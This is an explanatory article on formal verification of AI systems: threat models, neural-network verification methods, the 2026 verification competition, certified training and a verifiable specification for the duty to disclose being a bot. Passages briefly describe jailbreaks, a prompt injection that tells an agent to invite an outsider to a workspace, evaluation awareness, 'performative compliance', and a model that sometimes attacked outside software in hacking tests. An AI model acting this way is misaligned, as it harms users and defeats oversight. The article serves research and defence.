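# Formal guarantees that an AI system will obey rules and law under attack

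## What a guarantee of compliance under attack would say

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement in every case the proof covers. Engineers have used it for decades on processor designs, railway signalling and cryptographic code, where a single rare failure can do serious damage and an attacker may be looking for one. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, and to AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as sending an email or editing a file. The question is whether such a proof can show that an AI system will obey a rule, and ultimately the law, while someone tries to make it break the rule.

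As of December 2026, researchers can guarantee that an AI system will obey some narrow rules under attack, but not the law as a whole. They can prove properties of particular networks over particular ranges of inputs, and build checkers that provably stop an agent from taking certain actions. Nobody has certified that a general-purpose model obeys a body of law. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's task from start to finish. Run-time checks on actions carry guarantees only for single steps or short stretches of a plan. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examined a proposal to design agents that obey the law and concluded that no robust method could guarantee in advance that they would.

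### The formula and its parts

The guarantee one would want fits on a line:

∀ a ∈ A : S(a) ⊨ φ

The guarantee would be that, for every attack a in a set A, the behaviour of the system S under that attack satisfies the specification φ. A should include the case of no attack. All the difficulty lies in defining S, A and φ, and a claim of "provable safety" means little until its maker has done so for each.

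The system S may be a bare language model or a product built on one. A bare model only turns text into more text. A product usually adds filters, tools and permission checks, so a result about the bare model does not carry over to it. The product may be safer, because a filter catches a harmful answer, or less safe, because a tool turns a harmless-looking sentence into a bank transfer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives jailbreak results for the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI is explicit that they measure only one layer of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes judging models and safeguards together, with more weight on isolation during training and more on the model's own alignment once it has wider access. Both the model alone and the model with its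 safeguards are reasonable to measure, but they are different systems, and a figure for one cannot stand in for the other.

The specification φ is a statement, precise enough for a machine to check, of what the system may and may not do. The oldest benchmark in network verification, ACAS Xu, shows what that takes. Its network reads five measurements, among them the distance, angles and relative speeds between two aircraft, and picks one of five pieces of advice for avoiding a collision. As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, one of its properties is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. To check it, engineers turn "directly ahead and approaching" into intervals on the five numbers. The general pattern is

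∀ x : P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where f is the network, P picks out the inputs that matter and Q describes the acceptable outputs. This is the ideal formula with a network for S, the inputs that satisfy P for A, and Q for φ. A verifier then looks for a counterexample, an input that meets P and whose output violates Q, or shows that none exists.

For agents, the object is a plan, which Dantas and colleagues define as a finite sequence of actions. The specification is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, such as "the user logs in before the agent reads any data". A duty to take reasonable care has no such ready-made form. Legal terms also have open texture, which means that their application to unforeseen cases is not settled in advance. Lawyers and engineers can still write part of a duty as a normative specification, which expresses a duty, prohibition or permission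 taken from law, policy or ethics. The proof then covers only what they wrote, so if they left out an exception, a system can provably satisfy the specification and still break the law.

The last term, A, is what security researchers call the threat model, the stated set of things an attacker is assumed able to do. It normally covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, uses two attackers. One knows nothing of the defence and uses a fixed pop-up, while the other may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and read its responses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sort attackers by access. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters and internal states. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs,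 which sometimes include the model's numerical scores and sometimes only the final text. They also point out that cryptography sets an ambitious standard, since its formal definitions of security typically cover all possible attackers within some limit on computation.

Guarantees about neural networks seldom come near that. Typically, A is "all images within a small distance of this one image". Some certificates instead assume an attacker who tampers with the training data but not the input. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) builds on a method of this sort, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. Changing one training example can corrupt at most one model, which at worst moves one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. So k changed examples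 can't change the winning answer if its lead is at least 2k + 1. A lead of 51 votes, for example, withstands 25 changes. The arithmetic is correct, but the guarantee doesn't protect against someone who rewords the prompt, because A doesn't include rewording.

### Certain, probable, and proved by what

The formula above admits no exceptions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a compliant answer on Monday and a forbidden one on Tuesday, and a more attainable goal is often a bound on probability:

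for every a in A, Pr[ S(a) ⊨ φ ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the largest chance of failure the guarantee allows. The bound in the displayed formula holds for even the worst attack in the set. A similar-looking but much weaker claim bounds the chance of failure when a is drawn at random from a distribution of typical inputs. It is weaker because it averages over attacks, and an attacker has no reason to choose an average one.

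A guarantee can also be probabilistic because of how it is proved. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. From the vote, one can infer, with a stated confidence, that no change below a certain size would alter the result. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, such certificates suit individual perception components. Certifying how a whole model follows instructions remains hard.

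A program called a verifier has to establish the claim, whatever its form. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. One that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, though less harmful than one that always answers "proved". Many practical tools are sound but not complete, so an answer of "unknown" from one of them is not evidence of danger. For agents, Dantas and colleagues found no single approach that is sound and complete, handles large systems, keeps the meaning of the original requirement in its specification, and still lets the agent get its work done.

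A successful run produces a certificate, which is a proved statement about one model, one property and one set of inputs. Retraining changes the model, so the certificate does not cover the new version.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. Cordeiro and colleagues recount the case that made the problem famous, in which Szegedy and co-workers changed an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the network classified the image differently. This discovery led to the most studied specification in verification, local robustness, which requires that the model give the same answer for every input within a stated distance of one given input.

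A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce what it was trained to refuse. Nasr and colleagues used automated search to find one that presented a request for dangerous technical information as background for a spy thriller. The attacker is the user, and a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, so A is, in principle, everything a user can type.

Prompt injection hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, to redirect what the agent does. The attacker is a third party and the victim is usually the user, who may lose private data or find that the agent has sent emails in their name. Another attack in the same study posed as an access-policy notice and told the agent that it had to invite an outsider to the company's chat workspace before continuing the user's task. For this threat, A contains everything an outsider can place on a page or in a message, while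 the user's own request stays honest.

### Why testing cannot supply the guarantee

Suppose a tester randomly samples 10,000 of the prompts that users send, and the system breaks the rule on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 0.0003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails on less than about 0.03% of such prompts. This bound is informative for ordinary use, although a service that handles a million prompts a day could still fail about 300 times a day within it.

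A score from random testing means very little against an attacker. Suppose only one prompt in a billion makes the system fail. Ten thousand random trials would have a one in 100,000 chance of hitting a failure, so the tester would almost certainly report a perfect score. But an attacker who searches for and finds one of those prompts can send it repeatedly, and may succeed every time. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, whereas most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

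Persistence helps an attacker even without much cleverness. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted the attack on 99.79% of queries. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 3% in 15 attempts and 88% in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from each refusal. On a harder set of 1,810 curated attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the previous model. This is real progress, but it makes successful attacks less frequent without ruling them out.

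A test in which the model commits no violations is also not a guarantee. OpenAI planted two services as bait in a set of very difficult hacking exercises, and GPT-6 Astra never attacked them. In the model's system card, OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. The card also describes other simulated hacking challenges, set by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model sometimes attacked outside software projects. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

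Defences built as separate filters have the same problem. A guardrail classifier is a model that screens a language model's prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones. Developers test the strongest classifiers by red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) accepts that the results are impressive but classes the safety claims as heuristic, because they depend on which attacks the testers thought to try.

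The 0.03% bound also assumes that the system behaves in the test as it does in use. This assumption is getting harder to defend because some models show evaluation awareness, the recognition that they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found GPT-6 Astra expressing such awareness in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of good or bad alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Such counts may also be too low, since OpenAI has warned that reasoning about oversight may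 not stay legible in a model's written reasoning.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better because it expects a grade, or worse because it takes the scene for a harmless simulation. For a legal rule, the first case is the worrying one. Hernandez Delgado uses the term "performative compliance" for an agent that appears lawful under evaluation but behaves otherwise once oversight weakens. If A contains the inputs of both the test and real use, a proof holds for both, whether or not the model can tell them apart.

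The kinds of guarantee now on offer differ mainly in how they fill in the formula.

| Kind of guarantee | Property proved | Attacker covered | Part of the system covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over a region of inputs | Every input in the region gives an acceptable output | Anyone who can choose any input inside the region, and none outside it | One trained network |
| Probability bound from randomised smoothing | The answer stays the same under small changes, with stated confidence | Someone who can alter the input up to a fixed size | A classifier or perception component, run with added noise |
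| Certificate against poisoned data | The answer survives k changed training examples | Someone who tampers with the training data | A vote among separately trained models |
| Runtime enforcement (checking each proposed action and blocking those that break a rule) | No action that breaks the written rule goes ahead | Anyone who can influence the model but cannot alter or bypass the checker | The actions that pass through the checker |
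| Proof about effects in the world | Consequences stay within stated limits, if a mathematical model of the surroundings is right | Whatever interference that model includes | The system together with its modelled environment |

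## Proving a property for every input in a region

A trained neural network is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, so a classifier that runs without random noise always gives the same output for the same input. *Lecture 8* (2024), from a University of Pennsylvania course on trustworthy machine learning, treats such a network as a program without loops. This makes proofs easier, because proving a property of a program with a loop usually requires the programmer to supply a statement that stays true on every pass.

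A verifier must either find a counterexample, an allowed input with a forbidden output, or prove that none exists. A counterexample disproves the property, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. Proving that none exists is harder because the set of allowed inputs usually contains infinitely many points, so the verifier has to analyze whole ranges at once.

Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLUs, or rectified linear units. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z). The neuron is active when z is positive, passing z on unchanged, and inactive when z is negative, outputting 0. Its behaviour in either state is linear and easy to analyse. Analysis is harder when a neuron is active for some inputs in a range and inactive for others.

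### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs with y above 1.5. A person can see that y is the distance between x1 and x2, which never exceeds 1, but a verifier needs a method that also works on networks with thousands of neurons.

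The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. Since x1 and x2 lie in [0, 1], both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie in [−1, 1]. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1], and adding their upper limits gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. In fact y cannot reach 2, because h1 = 1 requires x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, while h2 = 1 requires the reverse. Interval arithmetic misses this because it does not track that the two neurons share their inputs. The verifier now has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it must return "unknown" or do more work.

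The extra work is to split the problem into two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so y = x1 − x2 ≤ 1. If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1, so again y ≤ 1. These cases cover every allowed input, so y is always below the limit the property sets.

In branch and bound, the verifier first computes a bound for the whole region. If the bound is too weak, it splits the region, bounds each piece, discards the pieces where the property holds and splits the rest again. It stops when no pieces remain, when it finds a counterexample or when time runs out. The method is complete in principle for ReLU networks, because the network is linear on any piece where the verifier has fixed every neuron as active or inactive. Linear programming, an efficient way to maximise a linear function under linear constraints, then gives the exact maximum on that piece.

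The verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. If it cuts the square of inputs into quarters at 0.5 on each axis, plain intervals give y ≤ 1 on every quarter. Input splitting works well with two inputs, or five, but a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would produce 2^3,072 pieces.

In the example, one split decided both neurons because the input to h2 is minus the input to h1. Neurons usually aren't linked this way, and each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Ten undecided neurons can give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 can give up to about 2 × 10^90. Much of the work in verification is therefore leaving fewer neurons undecided, or finding bounds tight enough that their state doesn't matter.

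Linear bound propagation is the main way to get better bounds. For each neuron it keeps linear formulas in the inputs where interval propagation keeps only two numbers. When z ranges over [−1, 1], ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. So

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2

In the sum, x1 and x2 cancel and leave y ≤ 1. This proves the property without any split.

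Linear bounds can be too loose to prove a property that holds. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar network as its running example, with y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) over the same square. The true maximum is 2. The first neuron is stable, meaning its input never changes sign, so it needs no approximation. The second is unstable, and bounding it with the same straight line as before gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which reaches 2.5 when both inputs are 1. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 lowers the bound to 2. A verifier using these linear bounds would therefore need the split to prove y ≤ 2.2.

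### Reluplex and the worst case

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed how to limit the splitting on a realistic network. Their program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It gives every neuron a provisional input and output, which may at first break the ReLU rule, for example an input of 0 with an output of 0.5. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs of that neuron. It also tightens the limits on each value, which often determines whether other neurons are active or inactive without splitting them. After the program had split about 10% of the neurons, the rest often needed no splits.

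The test case was ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. The prototype's 45 networks, with 300 ReLU neurons each, take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in defined situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking another property, about distant and much slower aircraft, took about four and a half days of computing for 41 networks and timed out on the other four.

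Some properties turned out to be false, including one requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples to it in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. When a verifier shows that a network breaks a rule, people still have to judge whether the rule was right.

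The same paper contains the field's best-known hardness result, which is that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it, in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network. To show that finding one can be hard, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle, into networks. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

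1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up one such expression per clause, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if all of them hold. A few more neurons force the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that quickly settled every network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this argument and repaired them. For example, a counterexample consists of real numbers, and the original proof did not rule out numbers too long to write down efficiently. They closed this gap by guessing the state of each neuron and solving the linear program that remains. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. *Parameterized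 Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that even approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

These theorems limit what a verifier can achieve across all networks. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though the question was still open in December 2026. If they are right, no algorithm settles every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. NP-completeness does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. It also does not imply that some true properties have no proof, because checking all the cases always works eventually. A proof that P = NP would not by itself give a usable verifier, since a polynomial-time method can still be far too slow.

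Verification problems that are hard in theory can sometimes be solved in practice. For a benchmark in the field's annual competition, Edoardo Manino turned 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, into networks much like those in the hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

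### The 2026 competition

Each VNN-COMP instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers rescale each benchmark's scores so that the best tool gets 100. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so a perfect total was 2,400. A benchmark could enter this track only if at least half of the participants voted for it, which probably favours problems that current tools can handle.

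| Tool | Score | Instances settled, of 3,373 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (ninth place) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner settled 94% of the instances, but more than a third of its answers were counterexamples, which show that the property fails. The 94% therefore measures how well the tool works, not the share of networks that behave well. Nearly a third of all instances come from a single benchmark of very small sentence classifiers.

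α,β-CROWN also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and runs the calculations on graphics processors. The α stands for a step that adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to make them tighter, and the β for a way of feeding each split back into the bounds. SuperSimple, which its author built as a deliberately minimal baseline, gives an idea of what branching adds. It tries a standard attack, then linear bounds with adjusted slopes, and then gives up. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of that gap may reflect network types that it handles less well, but attacks are plainly the easier half of the job.

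Vibecheck, a verifier written largely by AI, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using mostly the model Opus 4.8. It combines several known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its makers describe as "maybe new". Its score was 97% of the winner's, while nnenum, an older tool from the same university, came eleventh. The competition's organisers, who include Bak, counted no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN, but a false "proved" is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample.

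### Why the size of the network is a poor guide

The competition's detailed results show little relation between the number of parameters in a network and the difficulty of proving something about it.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that the property covers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 (300 neurons) | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 settled: 139 proved, 47 refuted |
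| VGG16, photo classifier | 138 million | One photo, with changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 proved |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Views from a camera after a minute shift or turn | 99 of 100 settled: 93 proved, 6 refuted |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One small image, with each value changed by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 proved by α,β-CROWN |
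| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | One photo of a sign, with one of five sizes of change | 36 of 45 settled, all refuted |

Tools have become faster at verifying ACAS Xu. In 2017, Reluplex took hours or days to check its properties. Three tools have since settled every instance of the same properties within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and many runs took only two or three seconds, although the hardware was different.

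α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because the number of neurons that the allowed changes leave undecided matters more than the parameter count. If the region is so small that no neuron switches between active and inactive inside it, the network is a single linear function there, and the proof needs no splitting. Some of the VGG16 instances allow only one pixel to change. The MetaRoom regions are also tiny, with camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark includes networks of up to 67 million parameters, but they have just two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 of its instances.

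The two vision transformers have around 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances open. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and these are miniature versions with two and three layers and three attention heads per layer. Attention multiplies computed values together and passes them through a function called softmax. Straight lines fit these operations less closely than they fit a ReLU. The benchmark also excludes instances that simple linear bounds could easily prove, so α,β-CROWN would settle a larger share than 123 of 200 on typical images.

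One tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, but this figure may be unreliable. The organisers penalised ACT for wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark excluded instances with known counterexamples, so there was little chance of catching a false proof.

The difficulty of a proof can even depend on how the network is written. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons, so the same properties hold but are harder to prove. On the ReluSplitter benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 instances, while PyRAT settled 94.

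Two of the three traffic-sign networks classify more than 95% of German road signs correctly, but no tool proved a robustness property for any of the three. High accuracy on ordinary images does not make a network robust, and often the property cannot be proved because it is false.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

If a network is hard to verify, developers can try to train one that is easier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. Certified training reduces an upper limit on the error over the whole region around each example, typically computed with interval bounds. This favours weights for which the bounds are tight. It would penalize a pair of neurons like h1 and h2 in the worked example, because their interval bound is twice the true maximum. This constraint also limits how closely the network can fit the data.

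For one of the competition's benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, a method that combines an interval-based error with the error on attacked examples. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change to the image alters the answer. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photos in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

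| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
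| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A change of 8/255 lets an attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to notice in most photos. To get a guarantee against this for 35.49% of the images, the developer has to accept a network that classifies about 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with well over 90% for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. The guarantee covers only shifts of up to 8 steps, so a shift of 9, a rotated picture or a sticker on the object can fall outside it.

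Only 1.34% of the verifier's runs timed out, so an attack exists for most of the images in the gap between 57.19% and 35.49%. The result for the wide network at 2/255 is less clear. Its certified accuracy is lower than the narrower network's, but 14.33% of its runs timed out, so it may be just as robust. Kaulen argues that verification time is becoming a bottleneck for this research, since better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees in reasonable time.

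### One image, or every input

Certified accuracy adds up many separate proofs of local robustness. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define the property for one input x and a distance ε:

∀ x′ : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

The formula fixes x, so each new image needs a new proof. It also doesn't require f(x) to be correct. A network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and does so under every small change to the image, is locally robust at that image. Alberti and colleagues explain that researchers have nonetheless concentrated on this property because, for images and text, specifying directly what the network should do is often impractical or impossible, whereas "give the same answer nearby" is always well defined.

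The regions cover very little of the space of possible inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, the box of changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value takes up about one part in 10^3,694 of it. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so the fraction exaggerates the problem. But nearly all the real photos a deployed system will receive also lie outside the boxes around its test images.

A partial remedy is to run the verifier on each input as it arrives. If an attacker has altered a photo by at most ε and the verifier proves local robustness at the altered photo, the original lies within the proved region, so the network would have given the same answer for the original. When the proof fails, the system has to decline to answer or pass the case to a person. With certified accuracy at 35%, this would happen for a large share of inputs, and a proof can take minutes.

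Other properties cover a region that people have defined by what the inputs represent. The ACAS Xu rule about an aircraft directly ahead holds for every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated ranges, whether or not anything similar appeared in the training data. The competition's cersyve benchmark goes further and covers every state of a small control system within fixed limits. These proofs are much closer to what a safety rule requires, but the cersyve networks have just 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Three tools settled all 12 cersyve instances and refuted the property in half of them.

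Global robustness requires a network to give the same answer for any two inputs that are close together, anywhere in the input space. No useful classifier can do this for every such pair. If someone changes a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog by tiny steps, the label has to switch at some step, and the pictures just before and after that step are almost identical. Researchers therefore apply the requirement only to confident answers. An earlier definition required that no small change could turn a confident answer into a different one. Athavale and colleagues found this too strict for some networks that seem secure, so they require agreement only when the network is confident about both inputs. This makes sense if a person reviews the unconfident cases.

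Comparing two runs takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues encoded the comparison as two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons, and succeeded only on small networks. According to Athavale and colleagues, previous methods for confidence-based global robustness could handle at most 15 ReLU neurons. By tracking the difference between the two runs directly, their tool handles up to 500 neurons in a wide network, or six layers of 50, with as many as 561 inputs. Tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons.

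Even global robustness would not show that a network obeys a rule, because it requires only that nearby inputs get the same answer, and that answer can be forbidden. A rule applies to every input that meets its conditions. For the ACAS Xu properties, an engineer can state those conditions in a few lines as limits on five flight measurements, but nobody has a general way to state a rule's conditions in terms of the pixels of a photo or the words of a request.

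## Stating a duty about language so that a verifier can check it

The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine is a good test case because it is short and most people would agree on what it requires. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI system. The information must be clear and must come no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply where the fact is obvious, in the circumstances, to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Nor does it apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, unless the public can use them to report a crime.

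Much of this needs no proof about a neural network, because ordinary software can show a notice above every chat or play a recorded greeting at the start of every call, whatever the language model does afterwards. The network matters when a user misses or doubts the notice and asks whether they are talking to a machine. A 2018 California law made it unlawful for a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and a bot that answers "no, I'm a person" would clearly risk breaking a rule like that. To avoid giving that answer, the system must first recognise the question, however it is worded. Researchers have stated this narrower task in a form that a verifier can check.

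### From a question to a box of numbers

Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, collected 6,800 short messages and sorted them by whether a chatbot should respond by saying that it is not human. It should for 2,720 messages (the positive examples) and should not for 3,400 (the negative examples). The other 680 are ambiguous. They produced the positive examples from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling sentences from parts. Combining two openings ("are you a" and "am i talking to a") with six endings (such as "robot" and "real person") gives 12 questions, and the full grammar can generate more than 100,000. Many of the negative examples are meant to be mistaken for positive ones, such as "do you like robots?".

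Some of the labels are debatable. "Are you a nice person?" counts as a question about identity, but "are you a nice robot?" is ambiguous, because the user may already know the answer and be asking about "nice". "Do you have feelings?" is labelled negative, because confirming that the system is a machine would not answer it. The labelling guide covers more than 35 categories of message, and Gros and colleagues accept that others could reasonably decide the edge cases differently. The specification therefore depends on judgements about what the duty requires, which are made before any mathematics begins.

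The grammar is a formal specification of the question, and Gros and colleagues measured how much it misses. They collected 370 new messages, made up of questions and near misses, from 31 more people. A program that checked each message against the grammar raised no false alarms but recognised only 47.6% of the real questions. A classifier based on BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters, recognised 93.7%. Covering real language well seems to require a learned classifier, which is much harder to prove anything about.

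Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, built the proof task from these messages. As a precaution, they merged the ambiguous examples with the positive ones, which gave 3,400 messages in each class. They then automatically generated variants of each positive message, some with typing errors ("Are you a robt?") and some with altered words ("Can u tell me if you is a chatbot?"). In later experiments they also used Vicuna, an open chatbot, to rephrase whole sentences.

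A separate language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings land close together. Casadio and colleagues use lists of 30 numbers for verification. They draw a box around each message and its variants by taking the smallest and largest value in each of the 30 positions. For example, suppose the lists had only two numbers, and a question and its two variants landed at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.7). The box would cover every point whose first number is between 0.2 and 0.3 and whose second is between 0.4 and 0.7. Before drawing the boxes, they rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most, which makes the boxes smaller.

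The network to be verified reads the 30 numbers, passes them through 128 hidden neurons and produces one score for "positive" and one for "negative". It has about 4,200 parameters. For a box B, the property is

∀ x ∈ B : positive score of x > negative score of x

This has the same form as the ACAS Xu rule about an aircraft directly ahead, except that the box replaces the ranges of distance and angle. In 2024 the group contributed tasks of this kind to the annual verification competition as a benchmark called safeNLP, which also includes medical queries. Ladner and colleagues still used it in the 2026 competition.

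### How much of the question the proofs cover

Casadio and colleagues report, for each kind of region, the share of regions for which a verifier proved the property and the share of newly generated variants that fall inside any of the regions, whether proved or not.

| Region, for the R-U-A-Robot questions | New variants inside a region | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, best result after robust training |
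|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each question (0.005 in each direction) | 1.95% | 88.67% | 98.22% |
| Larger cube around each question (0.05 in each direction) | 38.47% | 1.79% | 18.46% |
| Box around each question and six word-level variants | 47.67% | 11.69% | 45.12% |
| One box for all the questions, cut back to exclude known negatives | 50.91% | 0% | 0% |

The tiny cubes have a high rate of proof, but they contain hardly any sentences except the one at the centre. The large box contains half of the new variants, but the verifier could prove nothing about it. The boxes drawn around variants do better on both measures than cubes of about the same volume, because their shape follows the way real sentences vary.

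Robust training searches each region for the point that the network gets most wrong and trains the network on that point. It raised the rate for the word-level boxes from about one in nine to nearly half. The rate before robust training was far below the network's 93.57% accuracy on ordinary test messages because a proof has to hold even at the worst point of a box.

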